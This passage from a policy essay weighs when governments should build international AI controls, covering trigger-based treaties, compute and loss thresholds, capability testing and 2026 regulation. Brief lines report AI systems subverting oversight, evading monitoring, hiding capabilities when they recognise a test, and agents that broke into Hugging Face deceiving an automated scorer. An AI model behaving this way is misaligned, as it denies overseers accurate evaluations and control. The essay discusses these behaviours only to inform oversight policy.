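where p is the chance that defense fails, q is the chance that the warning then comes too late to build anything, r is the share of the loss that the controls would prevent, D is the loss, and C is the cost of building early.

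As an illustration, if p is 20%, q is 50% and r is 30%, their product is 3%. Building early then pays if it costs less than 3% of the loss. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, the limit is $300 billion. In the table, one number changes at a time, then all three change together.

| Change from the example | Building early pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | 3% of the loss |
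| p is 5%, or 50% | 0.75%, or 7.5% |
| q is 10%, or 90% | 0.6%, or 5.4% |
| r is 5%, or 60% | 0.5%, or 6% |
| All three low, or all three high | 0.025%, or 27% |

The formula slightly understates the case for building early, because governments that wait may have to pay for the controls later anyway. In the example, there is a 10% chance that this happens because defense fails and the warning comes in time. Counting the later payment that building early avoids raises the limit from 3% to about 3.3%.

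The limit varies about a thousandfold between the lowest and highest assumptions, so the calculation can't settle the policy. But it helps identify where people disagree. Two people who both think defense has a 20% chance of failing can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them thinks treaties work.

The record of treaties is a reason to keep r low. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a study titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects." Treaties did better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. An AI agreement could borrow from these, for example by having members restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't meet its standards.

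C has to include the harm that controls can do, which may be much larger than the money spent on them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a permanent enforcement body comes under the control of people who do as much damage with it as the catastrophe would have done. That adds 2% of D to C and leaves only 1% of D for everything else. If the chance is 3%, the body isn't worth building even if it costs nothing to run.

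Cheap measures are much easier to justify. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defense, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). For the $10 trillion catastrophe, even the lowest limit in the table is $2.5 billion. But testing alone would prevent less of the loss than a working treaty, so its limit would be lower.

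### What governments can prepare and undo

The chance that a warning comes too late depends partly on how much work remains when it arrives. Suppose the warning is equally likely to come at any point in the six years before a catastrophe. If the controls take three years to build, the warning has a 50% chance of coming too late. If governments have already done the slow groundwork and need only one more year, the chance falls to 17%.

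Groundwork therefore weakens the case for building the expensive parts immediately. If q is 17% instead of 50%, governments should pay at most 1% of the loss for early controls, instead of 3%.

| Measure | Main cost | How easily governments can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI progress | Staff time, some confidentiality | Easily |
| Research on verification | Research budgets | Easily, though published methods may help cheats |
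| Incident hotlines | Very little | Easily |
| Draft treaties and standards | Negotiators' time | Easily, until states sign |
| A cap on AI training | Delayed benefits | They can lift it, but not recover the time |
| A standing enforcement body | Concentrated power | With difficulty, once it has staff, budgets and allies |

Some measurement has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues would add staff surveys and counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight, and they want governments to develop confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They expect the measures to be most useful together. For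 example, it would be a bad sign if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its research.

Scholefield and colleagues think several parts of an agreement are ready to use. AI companies could undergo audits of their security and management, as other high-risk industries do, and cloud providers could identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. Governments could also require companies to report harm, which Scholefield and colleagues consider crucial because people may support stronger measures only after seeing concrete harm. Chip tracking, dependable tests of dangerous capabilities and a well-chosen computing threshold need more research.

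In September, the White House took steps toward a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such a channel costs almost nothing and would be useful whether or not AI systems can defend against other AI systems.

States can also agree on a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. This would let them create an institution and schedule meetings before they know which limits they need. But the protocols may take too long. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its first binding emissions targets in 1997, but those targets took effect only in 2005. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas therefore recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them.

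Because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model, governments may also need a few early restrictions along with the groundwork.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

Under a trigger-based agreement, states decide now what evidence would oblige them to act, what they would then do, and how they would check one another. They postpone the most burdensome measures until that evidence appears. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments" of this kind, which take effect when an AI system shows a capability that the parties consider too dangerous.

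The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, used the idea to propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article for TIME in late 2024. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The public AI safety institutes of several countries would decide when that had happened. Companies could keep building AI for single tasks, such as climate modeling. They could also continue with more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure the article takes from nuclear reactors.

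Nobody can currently demonstrate a risk that low. To be 95% confident of it from experience alone, a company would need about 150,000 years of operation, combined across its systems, without a loss of control. Reactor engineers can instead calculate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data. The limit also applies to each model. If 50 systems each carried an annual risk of 0.002%, the combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

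The 2025 version by Scholefield and colleagues relies less on a single number. Countries would first select models for scrutiny based on computing power. Safety institutes or other public bodies would then test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If these bodies found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military systems too. Unlike some similar proposals, it has no exemption for an international research laboratory.

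States may sign a conditional promise to halt more readily than an immediate halt, because they may never have to keep it. But if the condition were met, the leading country might be months away from a decisive advantage, which would make the promise especially hard to keep. Other states would need evidence within weeks that the leader had stopped. Inspectors would therefore have to be in place before the condition was met, so states would need to set up verification early even though the treaty postpones the halt itself.

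### What a trigger would measure

A usable trigger has to measure something that outsiders can check, that tracks the danger, and that changes early enough for states to act. Suppose safety institutes test models every three months and states need six months to act on a bad result. The trigger then has to be set at a level that models reach at least nine months before they become dangerous. If progress doubles in speed, models go from that level to being dangerous in half the time, and the same trigger may come too late.

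Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms would also make any fixed threshold outdated.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a different measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss,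 and a lower loss means better prediction.

Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as hardware. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks this makes loss a much better basis for limits than computing power alone.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts loss as a research tool but finds it weak as a limit because it measures only the first stage of training. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Four OpenAI models show how much this omission matters.

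| Model | Loss after the first stage | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Kaplan, companies could also shift their loss figures by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and a loss limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to manipulate, but it gives a company more grounds for disputing that it has reached the limit.

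Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what governments care about. But small changes in a test's instructions can change a model's score considerably, and testers can't anticipate every way a model could do harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI as saying that such tests can't certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but a model that answers them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would use tests whose results are hard to dispute, such as a controlled trial with real novices. The trial with 153 novices was close to this, but companies had released stronger models by the time its results came out.

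A model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried hard to deceive an automated scorer, so a trigger based on scores alone is risky.

Someone also has to interpret the results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even with access to it, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what it meant. Inspectors working for rival governments would face more secrecy and more pressure to reach a convenient conclusion.

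The voting rule would matter too. Suppose that each of five safety institutes has an 80% chance of recognizing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their mistakes are independent.

- If all five must agree, they recognize a real danger only 33% of the time.
- If any one institute can order a halt, they almost never miss a danger, but there is a 23% chance of a false alarm.
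- If three must agree, they recognize 94% of dangers and almost never raise a false alarm.

In practice the institutes would use much of the same evidence and many of the same tests, so a majority would make more mistakes than this.

States could also handle uncertainty by changing who has to prove what. When the evidence is unclear, work continues under a rule that halts it only if somebody shows that a model is dangerous, but stops under a rule that requires developers to show that the model is safe. Because the tests are so immature, the choice between these rules could matter more than the exact threshold.

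### What exists in December 2026

No international agreement in force obliges anyone to stop developing a dangerous AI system. Britain hopes to begin one during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage risks, and AI benefits the public and is kept from bad actors. AISI is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

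As announced, the guardrails include no threshold and no duty to halt, but they could supply the reporting and outside checks that a trigger would need. The first guardrail may also be beyond present methods. AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

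Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20's existing work on AI is modest. The US Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) sets out voluntary aims, such as training workers and sharing good practice in adopting AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also seeking international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the talks stall, Britain could end up without either an agreement or a law.

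The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research.

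American states mostly require AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, according to The Paypers. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Amodei wants a federal law that goes further by requiring embedded outside evaluators and limiting the use of AI to improve AI, while leaving states free to be stricter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a federal law shouldn't stop states from setting their own rules for frontier AI.

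Some companies have acted without waiting for governments. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to judge how far Anthropic could fall behind its competitors, but not how much time the delay gives everyone else.

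In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. It bars a company from using a new frontier model to build more capable ones until a set time has passed. Anthropic is trying 14 days. If it kept that wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a legal minimum would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty.

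| Measure | Who has to act | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, above all the United States and China | Not yet negotiated |
| Incident hotline | The United States and China | Depends on the final terms |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions and member states | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | One state each | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Each leading company | No |
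| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Anthropic | No |

The company measures are the fastest to adopt but also the easiest to abandon. If one company stops at a limit and its rivals don't, the limit lasts only until a rival passes it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) dismisses the company's proposal as no limits at all. The criticism is fair as long as the companies don't set numerical limits or name an outside judge. A company that did both would be testing much of what a treaty would need.

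### The case against building early

The most direct objection is that people would also die because of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. With the 3% from the first example, early controls would prevent an expected 3 million deaths, so a cap that delayed the new medicine by more than three years would do more harm than good. If the catastrophe would kill 3 billion people, the delay would have to exceed 90 years to do more harm than good. People who fear extinction and people who fear a smaller catastrophe can therefore disagree about caps even if both are reasoning well.

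Amodei also argues that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This objection is strong when one country stops alone, but much weaker against an agreement that binds those states and lets inspectors check them. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research immediately as a signal to China, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as it can if the talks fail. The plan is attractive if China responds quickly, but it would use up part of the American lead if China doesn't.

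Early rules can also outlast their purpose. Officials build careers around them, companies build products around them, and established companies may defend rules that keep out newcomers. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study that proposes revising computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, far faster than states can ratify amendments. Letting safety institutes change the thresholds themselves would solve that problem, but it would give a small group of officials great power over a major industry.

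Finally, governments may prepare for the wrong threat. A treaty that regulated training runs but counted only the first stage of training would do little about gains from reinforcement learning. Limits on frontier models would not have stopped the attacks the NCSC reported in November, which relied mostly on cheap open models. Some scholars therefore prefer to strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards, which are easier to change than a treaty. They also doubt the major powers will agree on a treaty soon.

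These objections are much stronger against caps and enforcement bodies than against measurement, hotlines and draft texts. But even these preparations can go wrong if governments treat an unmet trigger as proof of safety, or if companies race to just below the threshold.

An expiry date would reduce the risk of lock-in. A cap could lapse after a year unless member countries voted to renew it, so removing a mistaken rule would not require a majority. But a country that wanted to race could wait for the vote.
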